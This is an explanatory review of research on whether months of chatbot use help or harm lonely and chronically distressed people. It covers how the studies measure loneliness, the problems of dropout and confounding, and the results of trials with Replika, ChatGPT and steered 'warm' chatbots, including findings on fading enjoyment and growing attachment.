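# Long-term chatbot use by lonely and chronically distressed people: who benefits and who is harmed

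## What do these studies measure, and what can a long study show?

A chatbot is a program that converses with its user in writing or speech. Simple ones date from the 1960s, but chatbots that can talk about anything, for months on end, came into wide use only with the large language models of the 2020s. Many people now turn to them for company or comfort. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports 28 million active users for Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, and 2.5 million for Replika, an app that offers a lasting artificial friend or partner. In a survey of 1,182 American Character.AI users who had all used it for more than a month, about half had used it for more than a year (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*).

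Some of these users are lonely, depressed, anxious or bereaved. It is hard to establish whether months of such conversation help them, harm them or have no effect, and the answer depends heavily on what researchers measured, whom they studied and what comparison they used.

### Loneliness, isolation and lasting distress

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking the closeness or company one wants. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the perceived absence of meaningful relationships and distinguish it from physical isolation. Socially isolated people have few contacts or little interaction with others, even if they are content with that. A student in a crowded hall of residence may be desperately lonely despite seeing other people every day.

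Researchers try to measure loneliness and social isolation separately. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with adults from the general population. Participants completed a loneliness questionnaire and the Lubben Social Network Scale, which counts the relatives and friends a person has recently seen or heard from, could confide in or could call on for help. Someone might feel less lonely after using a chatbot while that circle stays the same size, or even shrinks because chatbot use replaces time with friends (displacement).

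Distress also differs in how long it lasts. Many people feel low after a breakup or a bad month at work and recover within weeks without treatment. Chronic distress is depression, anxiety, grief or similar suffering that lasts for months or keeps returning. People tend to download an app or join a study when they feel unusually bad, so their scores usually move back towards their own normal level whatever they do next, which statisticians call regression to the mean. When the distress is passing, this change can be mistaken for a cure. Chronically distressed people can also feel better for two weeks, but that is weak evidence of how they will feel months later.

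### Three kinds of chatbot

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed mainly for friendship, romance or company. Mental-health chatbots are designed to reduce symptoms such as depression or anxiety, usually with psychotherapy techniques. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, handle many tasks, and some people also use them for support.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, uses nearly the same division and warns against applying evidence about one kind of chatbot to another. It found the strongest evidence for short-term symptom relief from mental-health chatbots, and still little evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness for long. A chatbot that delivers a course of structured exercises is a different product from one that simulates a partner, even if both run on the same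 language model.

People don't always use chatbots as the product labels suggest. Among the 331 people still using chatbots a year into Zhang and colleagues' survey, about 42% described their Character.AI characters as supportive companions and about 41% as a tool or assistant. ChatGPT users lean much further towards practical tasks, so findings about ChatGPT users in general mostly reflect practical use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 regular users for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). A fifth of them had never used an AI assistant socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected touched on relationships or personal reflection.

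### The questionnaires

Most long studies rely on questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. These are the main ones.

| Measure | Sample item | Score range |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | 20 to 80; higher is lonelier |
| Eight-item UCLA form (ULS-8) | "People are around me but not with me" | 8 to 32, or an average of 1 to 4 |
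| Single loneliness question | "I feel lonely" | Varies; 1 to 7 for Zhang and colleagues |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | 0 to 27; higher is worse |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" | 0 to 21; higher is worse |
| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0 to 100; higher is better |
| Emotional dependence, five items | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | Average of 1 to 5 |
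| Problematic use, 11 items | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" | Average of 1 to 5 |

The UCLA loneliness scale has no fixed score above which a person counts as lonely (*Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students*), so researchers report changes in score and seldom speak of recovery. The eight-item form correlates closely with the long one, at .91 in *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*, a study of Iranian students. It also avoids the word "lonely", which *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms among retirees* describes as a precaution against biased answers. A single direct item such as "I feel lonely" lacks that precaution and is a noisier measure than eight items. In their main analyses, Zhang and colleagues averaged this item with five others, on life satisfaction,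 good and bad mood, support and belonging, so their results concern wellbeing in general more than loneliness.

Even studies that use the same scale can offer different answer choices. Fang and colleagues used an American version with "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness*, a study of older people, used "never", "sometimes", "often" and "always". "Sometimes" scores three points on the first version and two on the second, so raw averages from different studies are a poor basis for comparison.

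The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 cover the past two weeks. Clinicians commonly read a score of 10 or more on either as a sign of at least moderate symptoms, but a single high score doesn't show whether someone has had symptoms for weeks or for years. Researchers need repeated scores or a clinical history to tell. The last PHQ-9 item concerns thoughts of death or self-harm, and some researchers use an eight-item version without it. The WHO-5 also covers two weeks but contains only positive statements, so a person's score can fall because they take little pleasure in life, even if they have no symptoms of illness.

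Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and feeling distressed when separated from it. Problematic use means compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life, and the eleven items that measure it include losing sleep, abandoning hobbies and lying about time spent on the chatbot. Another item is turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Distressed users hope to get this relief, so some of the score may come from use that helps them. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use at the start, close to the lowest possible score of 1, so a minority of them probably accounts for most of the variation.

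The studies share no threshold for "heavy use". Fang and colleagues' participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. The highest option on Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire is more than three hours a day. Their intensity score also includes how sorry users would be if the characters disappeared, so it measures attachment as well as time spent.

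### What 0.1 of a standard deviation means

Researchers often report their results as standardised coefficients, written β, which put scales of different lengths on a common footing. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. When a study compares two groups, the coefficient is roughly

β = (average change in one group − average change in the other) ÷ SD at the start.

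At the start of Fang and colleagues' trial, the average loneliness score was 2.22 on a 1-to-4 scale, with an SD of 0.77. A change of 0.1 SD would be 0.077, or about 0.6 of a point on the 8-to-32 total. The average of 100 people would change by that much if 62 of them each moved one answer by one step, say from "sometimes" to "rarely" feeling left out, and the other 38 did not change. On Zhang and colleagues' seven-step question, where the SD was 1.87, 0.1 SD is about a fifth of a step. On the PHQ-9, in a sample with an SD of 5 points, it would be half a point, while clinicians usually consider a change meaningful for a patient when it reaches about 5 points.

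When a study measures how much people use a chatbot, β is instead the difference in outcome, in SDs, between people whose use differs by one SD. Some papers mix standardised and raw units. Fang and colleagues standardised age and time spent but do not say they standardised loneliness, so their coefficient of 0.03 for daily time appears to mean 0.03 points on the 1-to-4 loneliness scale, or about 0.04 SD. A statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter, since a large enough sample will make even a very small effect significant.

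### What each design can show

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot or to something else. This spreads temperament and circumstances evenly across the groups, so a later difference between them most likely comes from what they received. But a trial can only show the effects of the things it compares. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned text or voice and the topic of conversation, but had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but they acknowledge that holidays or the season could account for it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) make the same criticism in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*.

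A repeated survey follows people who choose how much to use a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues surveyed participants twice, about 12 months apart. Such data can show what came first, and cross-lagged models use that order to test whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use. These models cannot rule out an unmeasured cause. For example, losing a job could give someone more time to chat and also make them less happy.

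Yuan and colleagues compared what people wrote in public before and after they took up Replika. They found 3,451 users of the discussion site Reddit who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts for a year on either side of their first appearance in a Replika forum. They then matched them with people who discussed other AI chatbots, people who discussed voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. Matching of this kind uses a propensity score, the estimated probability, given someone's earlier behaviour, that they would join the Replika group. The last step is a subtraction, called difference-in-differences:

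effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, matched others).

The method covers two years of ordinary life without relying on anyone's memory. But it measures what people write rather than what they feel, and a first post may come long after a first conversation. If a man turned to Replika because his marriage had just ended, comparing him with his matches would attribute the effects of the divorce to Replika, unless they were going through something similar.

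A randomised abstention trial assigns people to stop using chatbots, instead of assigning them to use one as the usual trial does. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people who already used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A case series is a set of clinical descriptions of individual patients, with no comparison group.

| Design | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
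| Randomised trial (Fang and colleagues) | Whether one option led to a different outcome from another during the trial | How either compares with an option nobody tested; what happens after the trial |
| Repeated survey (Zhang and colleagues) | How users change over months or years, and in what order | Whether use caused the change |
| Matched before-and-after comparison (Yuan and colleagues) | Whether users' posts changed more than those of similar people | Feelings nobody posted; the effect of events the matching missed |
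| Randomised abstention (Zhao and colleagues) | What a pause does to established users | What taking up the chatbot did; what an unwanted, permanent loss does |
| Case series | That something can happen, and in what circumstances | How often it happens, or whether the chatbot caused it |

### Who drops out

Attrition is the loss of participants during a study. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and ended with 981. They excluded, among others, anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which might easily happen during a depressive episode. Zhang and colleagues received follow-up responses from 439 of their 1,182 participants.

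Dropout this high can make a chatbot appear to reduce loneliness when it has no average effect. Suppose 100 lonely people start using a companion chatbot. After six months, 60 of them score 2 points better on the eight-item loneliness scale and 40 score 3 points worse. The gains and losses come to 120 points each, so the true average change is zero. Now suppose that 40% of the group, 10 who improved and 30 who got worse, never answer the final survey. Among the 60 who do answer, 50 improved and 10 got worse, so the average is an improvement of 1.2 points. With the spread of scores in Fang and colleagues' sample, that is nearly 0.2 SD.

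Dropout can also make outcomes look worse than they are. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who started with higher wellbeing were less likely to return, as were more intensive users. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure leaves out many of the happier people, so the difference is not good evidence of a marked decline. Much of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment website, and the researchers could not contact them.

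Random assignment keeps a trial's groups comparable only if similar people drop out of each. Zhao and colleagues kept 85.9% of those who gave up AI for two weeks but 74.3% of those who gave it up for a day, so the groups may have differed at the end in ways they did not at the start. Statistical corrections partly help. Zhao and colleagues' main method assumes that, after accounting for the answers already on record, the people who left resemble those who stayed. Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it. Neither method can fully correct for a participant who quit because the past week had been unbearable and never told the researchers.

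### Starting, continuing and stopping

There are three separate questions about chatbot use: whether starting helps, whether continuing helps, and whether stopping does harm. People often treat evidence on one as evidence on another. Researchers study the effect of starting by comparing new users with similar people who have not started. Zhao and colleagues point out that experiments that introduce people to AI provide evidence only about new adopters.

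Comparing established users who continue with equally established users who stop shows the effect of continued use. People who quit by choice may not be comparable to those who stay. Of the 439 people who returned to Zhang and colleagues' survey, 108 had left Character.AI, but intensive users had been much more likely to stay, so the two groups differed from the outset.

Stopping also adds the pain of separation. De Freitas lists sadness, grief and longing among the usual reactions to losing an attachment figure, and argues that companion chatbots can become one. A widow might sleep better in her first month with a companion app, be no better off by the sixth month than she would have been without it, and grieve when the company shuts it down. Starting, continuing and stopping would each have affected her differently. The effect of stopping also depends on how it happens. Zhao and colleagues'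 volunteers had agreed to do without AI for $40 a week and knew when they would get it back. People who could not bear the thought presumably did not sign up.

### Why the average may not hold for lonely or ill users

Much of the long-term evidence comes from samples of general adults. On average, participants in Fang and colleagues' study were at most moderately lonely, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. An average over such people can hide large effects in a few of them. If 10 people in 100 are chronically lonely and a chatbot lowers their loneliness by half an SD, while the other 90 become lonelier by a twentieth of an SD, the average change is almost zero. A small benefit to the 90 could likewise hide a serious harm to the 10. To detect either effect, researchers must include enough lonely people and look for moderators, which are characteristics, such as number of friends,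 that change how use relates to an outcome. Zhang and colleagues doubt that their results apply equally to all users, and name loneliness, support from other people, attachment style and earlier mental health as likely sources of difference.

A person who already answers "never" to nearly every item on a loneliness scale has no room to improve, so a study of contented people can miss a chatbot's benefits. Recruiting only people with high scores avoids this problem, but regression to the mean is strongest in that group, and without a comparison group researchers can easily mistake it for benefit. Such trials also commonly exclude people with active suicidal thoughts or psychosis, whose results might be quite different.

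## How long does the relief from talking to a chatbot last?

In most trials the relief is brief. People feel less lonely just after a supportive conversation with a chatbot, and they can get a similar benefit from another conversation the next day. Most studies of two to four weeks of daily use found no lasting fall in loneliness, although nearly all of their participants were students or adults from the general population who were only mildly lonely. The main exception is a five-month study of severely lonely Chinese students, who improved more with Replika than a comparison group did with ordinary university support.

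### After fifteen minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to a chatbot named Jessie, which ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Others talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person, texted another participant, used YouTube, or sat alone without a device. Before and after the 15 minutes, everyone rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale.

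| Activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot, believed to be a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Sitting alone | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot helped about as much as texting a stranger from the same website. Texting a friend might well have helped more.

The evidence that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube did is weaker. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that it did because loneliness fell significantly among chatbot users and not quite significantly among the 37 people who used YouTube. That doesn't establish that the two groups differ, and the gap between them was under 4 points. Chatbot users improved by fewer than 7 points, but their advantage over people who sat alone was almost 12 because sitting alone made people lonelier.

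These figures include only 227 of the 601 recruits, mostly because half failed a question that checked whether they had understood the survey. The results held when the researchers included the people who failed. The second row of the table needs more caution because it includes only the 37% who believed the story about a human partner, and they may have been the ones who found the conversation most satisfying.

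Chatbot users also felt less lonely afterward than they had predicted. Some of the benefit may have come from pleasant surprise, which would fade with repetition.

### After a week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test every day for a week in April 2024. They moved Jessie to a newer model, GPT-4, and gave it a memory of earlier conversations. One group of adults talked to it for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group only rated their loneliness, once a day. 314 chatbot users and 362 controls completed all seven days.

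The average chatbot user's score fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it, an improvement of 0.2 SD. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six days, so conversations were still helping at the end of the week.

The scores before each chat show better how long the relief lasts, because most of a day had usually passed since the previous conversation. De Freitas and colleagues compare the control group with chatbot users who had just finished talking, and who scored roughly 5 points lower. That puts the control average at about 35 or 36, almost the same as the chatbot users' average before their sessions. If relief had carried over from one day to the next, chatbot users should have begun lower than the controls. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the benefit of each conversation had gone by the time of the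 next.

Loneliness also gradually fell over the week in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that people may feel cared for when they are asked about their feelings every day. Without the control group, they could easily have attributed that decline to the chatbot.

More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because a chatbot session took about 20 minutes and the control survey took less than two. The researchers got similar results when they matched the groups on demographics and when they included the dropouts, but matching cannot fully correct for the uneven dropout.

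### Is it the feeling of being heard?

De Freitas and colleagues think that Jessie helped mainly by making people feel heard, which is the sense that someone understands their thoughts and feelings and responds with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they assigned 1,381 adults to use one of three chatbots for 15 minutes. All three ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. Jessie was warm and friendly. A general assistant would discuss any topic but offered no emotional response. The third could only convert units, do arithmetic and correct grammar.

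Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the third chatbot. On a 100-point measure of feeling heard, the three scored 71, 25 and 12. Using a mediation analysis, the researchers estimated that feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of Jessie's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant, and that it mattered more than how competent the chatbot seemed.

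The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's warm manner relieves loneliness for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that the relief comes from feeling heard, because the researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots but not to feeling heard. Participants also rated their loneliness and the chatbot's listening in the same sitting, and those in a good mood may have rated the listening more generously.

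### After two or three weeks

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether feeling heard by a reliably attentive chatbot would reduce loneliness over time in 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, some students chatted with "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Others texted another first-year student whom the researchers had picked at random, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the students filled in the UCLA loneliness scale before the study and again on day 15. In her thesis on the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), Li describes it as pre-registered, meaning the team put its plan on record in advance.

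Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. Their loneliness scores fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for students who used a chatbot and for those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Even the 9% drop is modest, since a student who started at 40 on the 20-item scale would have ended at about 36.

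Students reported a slightly less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. This daily benefit did not make them less lonely over the two weeks.

The trial also complicates the case for feeling heard, because the researchers found that Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. Students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by giving some students a chatbot that asked for their help.

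The human pairs may have done better for more ordinary reasons. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that they had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group or a party, and a third of the students in the peer group swapped contact details at the end. The trial therefore compared Sam with a possible new friend, which is a demanding standard. The comparison between Sam and the journal avoids these problems, and in it the chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

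*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* lasted a week longer and used a commercial companion. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 American adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They checked compliance with screenshots, and participants in both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, support and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

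This result does not rule out a modest benefit. By a standard calculation, a trial with groups of 78 and 77 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, so this trial could easily have missed a 0.2 SD fall in loneliness.

The one temporary difference was that Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one and two weeks, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game players. The gap had closed by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people, but it might equally mean that the conversations heightened a need for company without satisfying it.

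Guingrich and Graziano argue that Replika had an effect that the average doesn't show because it depends on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities such as feelings or consciousness to non-human things. People who wanted more company at the start anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), and those who anthropomorphised it more said that it had affected their social lives more (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern. But the reported effects were mostly positive, and the link between anthropomorphism and positive effects grew stronger over the three weeks.

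However, anthropomorphism was not associated with scores on the social health scale. People who see Replika as a caring friend may conclude that it has been good for them, whether or not their friendships have changed. Participants were not randomly assigned to see Replika as human, so the analysis cannot establish that anthropomorphism caused the reported benefits.

### Five months with Replika

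Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a much longer study with a more favourable result. Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo recruited 120 severely lonely full-time college students in China. Hedrih says the researchers randomly divided the students into two groups with similar loneliness scores at the start, but he does not describe how they randomised them.

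One group used Replika under a detailed plan. The students regularly told it how they felt, had deep conversations with it, completed its psychological assessments, and used it for help with their studies. The other group could attend mental health events and use the university's counselling rooms and online counselling. Lu and Guo also encouraged these students' teachers to talk to them more and pay attention to their psychological needs.

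After one, three and five months, the Replika group was significantly less lonely than the other group. It also had less social anxiety, more confidence in social situations and more psychological resilience. Both groups were severely lonely at the start, so regression to the mean should have reduced their loneliness about equally and cannot by itself explain the difference.

The comparison group had access to counselling, which on paper makes the result more impressive than an improvement over a waiting list. But a student in that group might never have visited the counselling room, while the Replika students had a schedule to follow. Some of the difference could come from having a regular activity and a research team that expected it to work. Hedrih also notes that the students probably knew which group was supposed to improve, and that they rated their own loneliness.

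Hedrih doesn't report the size of the difference or how many students dropped out. With 120 participants, a few unhappy students leaving the Replika group could have changed the result noticeably. The students were also still using Replika at every follow-up, so their lower scores are evidence that the benefit can last for five months of continued use, but not that it would last after they stopped.

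### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran by far the largest experiment of the group. They tested what happens when a chatbot shows more relationship-seeking behaviour, by which they mean humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, disclosures that become more personal over time, and signs of interest in the user.

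An obvious way to vary this behaviour is to instruct the chatbot to be friendly or formal. But a user can undo such an instruction by asking for a different style. Kirk and colleagues changed the model from the inside. As a language model works out a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a further list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies, so that it captured the difference between them. They then added some multiple of it, λ, to the model's own numbers during each conversation:

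steered state = original state + λ × steering vector.

A positive λ makes the model warmer, a negative one makes it colder, and zero leaves its behavior unchanged. The researchers used five values, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5, and confirmed with 297 people that the chatbot seemed steadily more sociable as λ increased while remaining coherent. In simulated attempts to talk the model out of its assigned manner, it kept that manner far better with steering than with written instructions.

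In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who began, 1,820 reached the final session, which is low dropout for a trial of this length. In a second trial, 1,506 different people had a single session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey after a month without further contact with the chatbot.

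In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Interest in the warm chatbots declined a little each day, as one would expect from habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. But slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging over time. They rated the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

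Ratings peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models. The typical one released in 2025 scored about +0.3, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the dose people liked most.

Warm chatbots also improved people's mood by 2.5 points just after a conversation. This benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the final measures of wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with the cold versions, the warm chatbots changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals, which give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data,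 are narrow enough to nearly rule out a worthwhile average benefit from the chatbot's warmth.

A benefit from talking to any chatbot is harder to rule out, because everyone in the main trial talked to one. The closest evidence comes from comparing the two trials. People who discussed their feelings every weekday for a month ended with almost the same emotional health as people who had a single session, a difference of 0.01 SD. Those who discussed politics for a month did slightly better, by 0.09 SD. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something more useful to them. They did not randomly assign people between the two trials, though, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

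The result casts doubt on the idea that feeling heard reduces loneliness in the long run. People with a warm chatbot gave higher ratings, by 10 points out of 100, for feeling understood by it and connected to it, but their social health did not improve. Ratings of being understood also declined over the four weeks, and faster with the warm versions. Feeling heard may relieve loneliness only while the impression is fresh.

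### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Kirk and colleagues interpret these changes using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure someone takes in an experience, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually occur together, but not always. For example, many people keep opening a social media app that they stopped enjoying long ago.

The researchers measured wanting by asking participants each week how much they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure, which they call separation distress, was 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. It rose over the month in every group, and fastest with the warm chatbots. So people became more reluctant to part with the warm chatbots while finding them less engaging.

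Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants knew the conversations were about to end for good. Some of the increase in sadness may reflect that ending rather than a growing attachment.

Other findings suggest the same thing, however. People who had used a warm chatbot for a month rated themselves 6 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later. At the end of the main trial, the researchers told participants that they would shut down the chatbot and offered them the chance to say goodbye to it in unpaid time. Forty-four per cent did so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, although this is another comparison between non-randomised groups.

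Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed:

| Over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking fell, wanting rose | 23.0% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose, wanting fell | 13.8% |

The researchers regard liking a chatbot less while wanting it more as a sign that dependency may be forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. One more showed it for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political conversations with a cold one.

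The 23% figure comes from the main classification, which uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who is becoming seriously attached. It is therefore not a rate of addiction, and participants' wellbeing did not measurably suffer. Comparing the warm and cold versions is more informative because both groups went through the same classification and the same final week.

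Separate smaller studies have found fading interest and growing attachment. Guingrich and Graziano describe one in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older social chatbot, over three weeks. They became less attracted to it and told it less about themselves. In another, people who used popular chatbots for personal conversations over five weeks became more attached to them but not more dependent. They also reported increasingly liking time with other people, which is some evidence against the concern that a month of use makes people withdraw.

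### Why do the results conflict?

| Length | Participants | Chatbot compared with | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Online workers | Person, YouTube, sitting alone | Less lonely straight afterwards |
| 7 days | General adults | A daily survey | Less lonely straight after each chat |
| 14 days | First-year students | Student peer, journal | No more effect on loneliness than the journal |
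| 21 days | General adults | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| 4 weeks | Representative UK adults | Colder versions of the chatbot | No benefit to emotional or social health from warmth |
| 5 months | Severely lonely students | Campus support and access to counselling | Less lonely at 1, 3 and 5 months |

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from when researchers questioned participants. At UBC, students felt better after chatting with Sam, but on day 15 they were no less lonely than the journal group. Kirk and colleagues' participants likewise had better moods after talking to a warm chatbot, but no better wellbeing at the end of the month. In each study, the people and the chatbot were the same at both points, so the improvement most likely wore off. Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial cannot settle whether the relief lasts, because it had no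 group without a chatbot.

Timing does not explain the results of the five-month study, unless the students happened to fill in their questionnaires soon after talking to Replika. Hedrih does not report the time between the two.

The measured benefit also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Chatbots compare best with 15 minutes of enforced solitude, which makes people lonelier. They do about as well as a journal or a word game, and worse than a fellow student who might become a friend. Each comparison is valid for a different question, and solitude may be the most realistic one for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone with nothing to do. But Lu and Guo's comparison group was offered more support than any of the others, so a weak comparison probably doesn't explain their favourable result, unless few students used that support.

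Differences between products explain less than one might expect. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect from using Replika, while Lu and Guo found a lasting one. Their participants used it differently. Guingrich and Graziano's American adults chatted as they pleased for ten minutes a day, while Lu and Guo's Chinese students followed a programme with assessments and help with academic work. That programme somewhat resembles mental-health chatbots, and it may have helped in ways that open-ended company does not. A more capable model might also hold people's interest for longer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was much smaller than the leading systems of the time.

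The studies also differ in who took part. Lu and Guo selected people with severe loneliness. The average UBC student rarely felt deeply isolated, and De Freitas and colleagues' participants started with loneliness scores of about 36 out of 100. People who are not very lonely have little room to improve, and many of them have friends to see after the conversation. Dunn suggests that a companion chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults, than for students surrounded by potential company.

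The large trials do little to test this idea. Kirk and colleagues adjust for participants' starting scores in their main analyses but do not report whether the loneliest people responded differently from the rest. Guingrich and Graziano came closer by sorting their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31, with more loneliness, more mental health conditions and lower self-esteem, and a less vulnerable group of 47. The two groups reported social effects of similar strength. With so few people, only a large difference would have shown up, and the researchers compared how strongly people thought Replika had affected them, not how much their loneliness changed.

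The five-month result may therefore be due to how lonely the students were, but the structured plan, the longer duration and the expectations of everyone involved could also explain it. A convincing test would give some severely lonely people open-ended conversation and others an equally regular activity, then measure their loneliness at least a day after the last session.

It would also matter whether those people had wanted a chatbot. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing. Only 14 of the 65 Replika users had kept chatting, and six of those 14 were still chatting when surveyed.

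## Do heavier users become lonelier, or do lonelier people use chatbots more?

Outside trials, people choose how much they use chatbots, and lonely people have more reason to use them. Heavy users can therefore be lonelier on average than light users even if chatbots don't affect anyone's loneliness.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely and score 24 on the eight-item loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 14. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the others. Nobody's score changes during the study.

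| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 people, average 24 | 100 people, average 24 |
| Not lonely | 80 people, average 14 | 720 people, average 14 |
| Everyone | 180 people, average 19.6 | 820 people, average 15.2 |

Heavy users are more than 4 points lonelier than light users, even though the chatbot has not affected their loneliness. Being lonelier led them to use it more, which researchers call reverse causation.

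Researchers can deal with this by adjusting for starting loneliness, which amounts to comparing heavy and light users who began with the same score. Those users are in the same row of the table, and within each row the difference between them is zero.

But adjusting for starting loneliness cannot remove the effect of something that happens later. Suppose that the 800 contented people all start with a loneliness score of 14, and 40 of them go through a breakup in the middle of the study. Their loneliness rises to 22, and half of them start using a chatbot heavily because their evenings are empty. Among the other 760, loneliness stays at 14 and a tenth are heavy users, as before. At the end, the heavy users among the 800 average 15.67 and the light users 14.23. Adjusting for starting scores changes nothing because they were all the same, so heavy chatbot use appears to have made people lonelier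 by about 1.4 points. In fact, the difference is due to confounding, because the breakups caused both the loneliness and the extra chatbot use.

Adjusting for starting loneliness can also hide a real effect. If a man has talked to a chatbot every night for two years before a study begins, his starting score already includes any effect from those years. If the chatbot made him lonelier in the first year and has had no further effect, the study will miss that increase.

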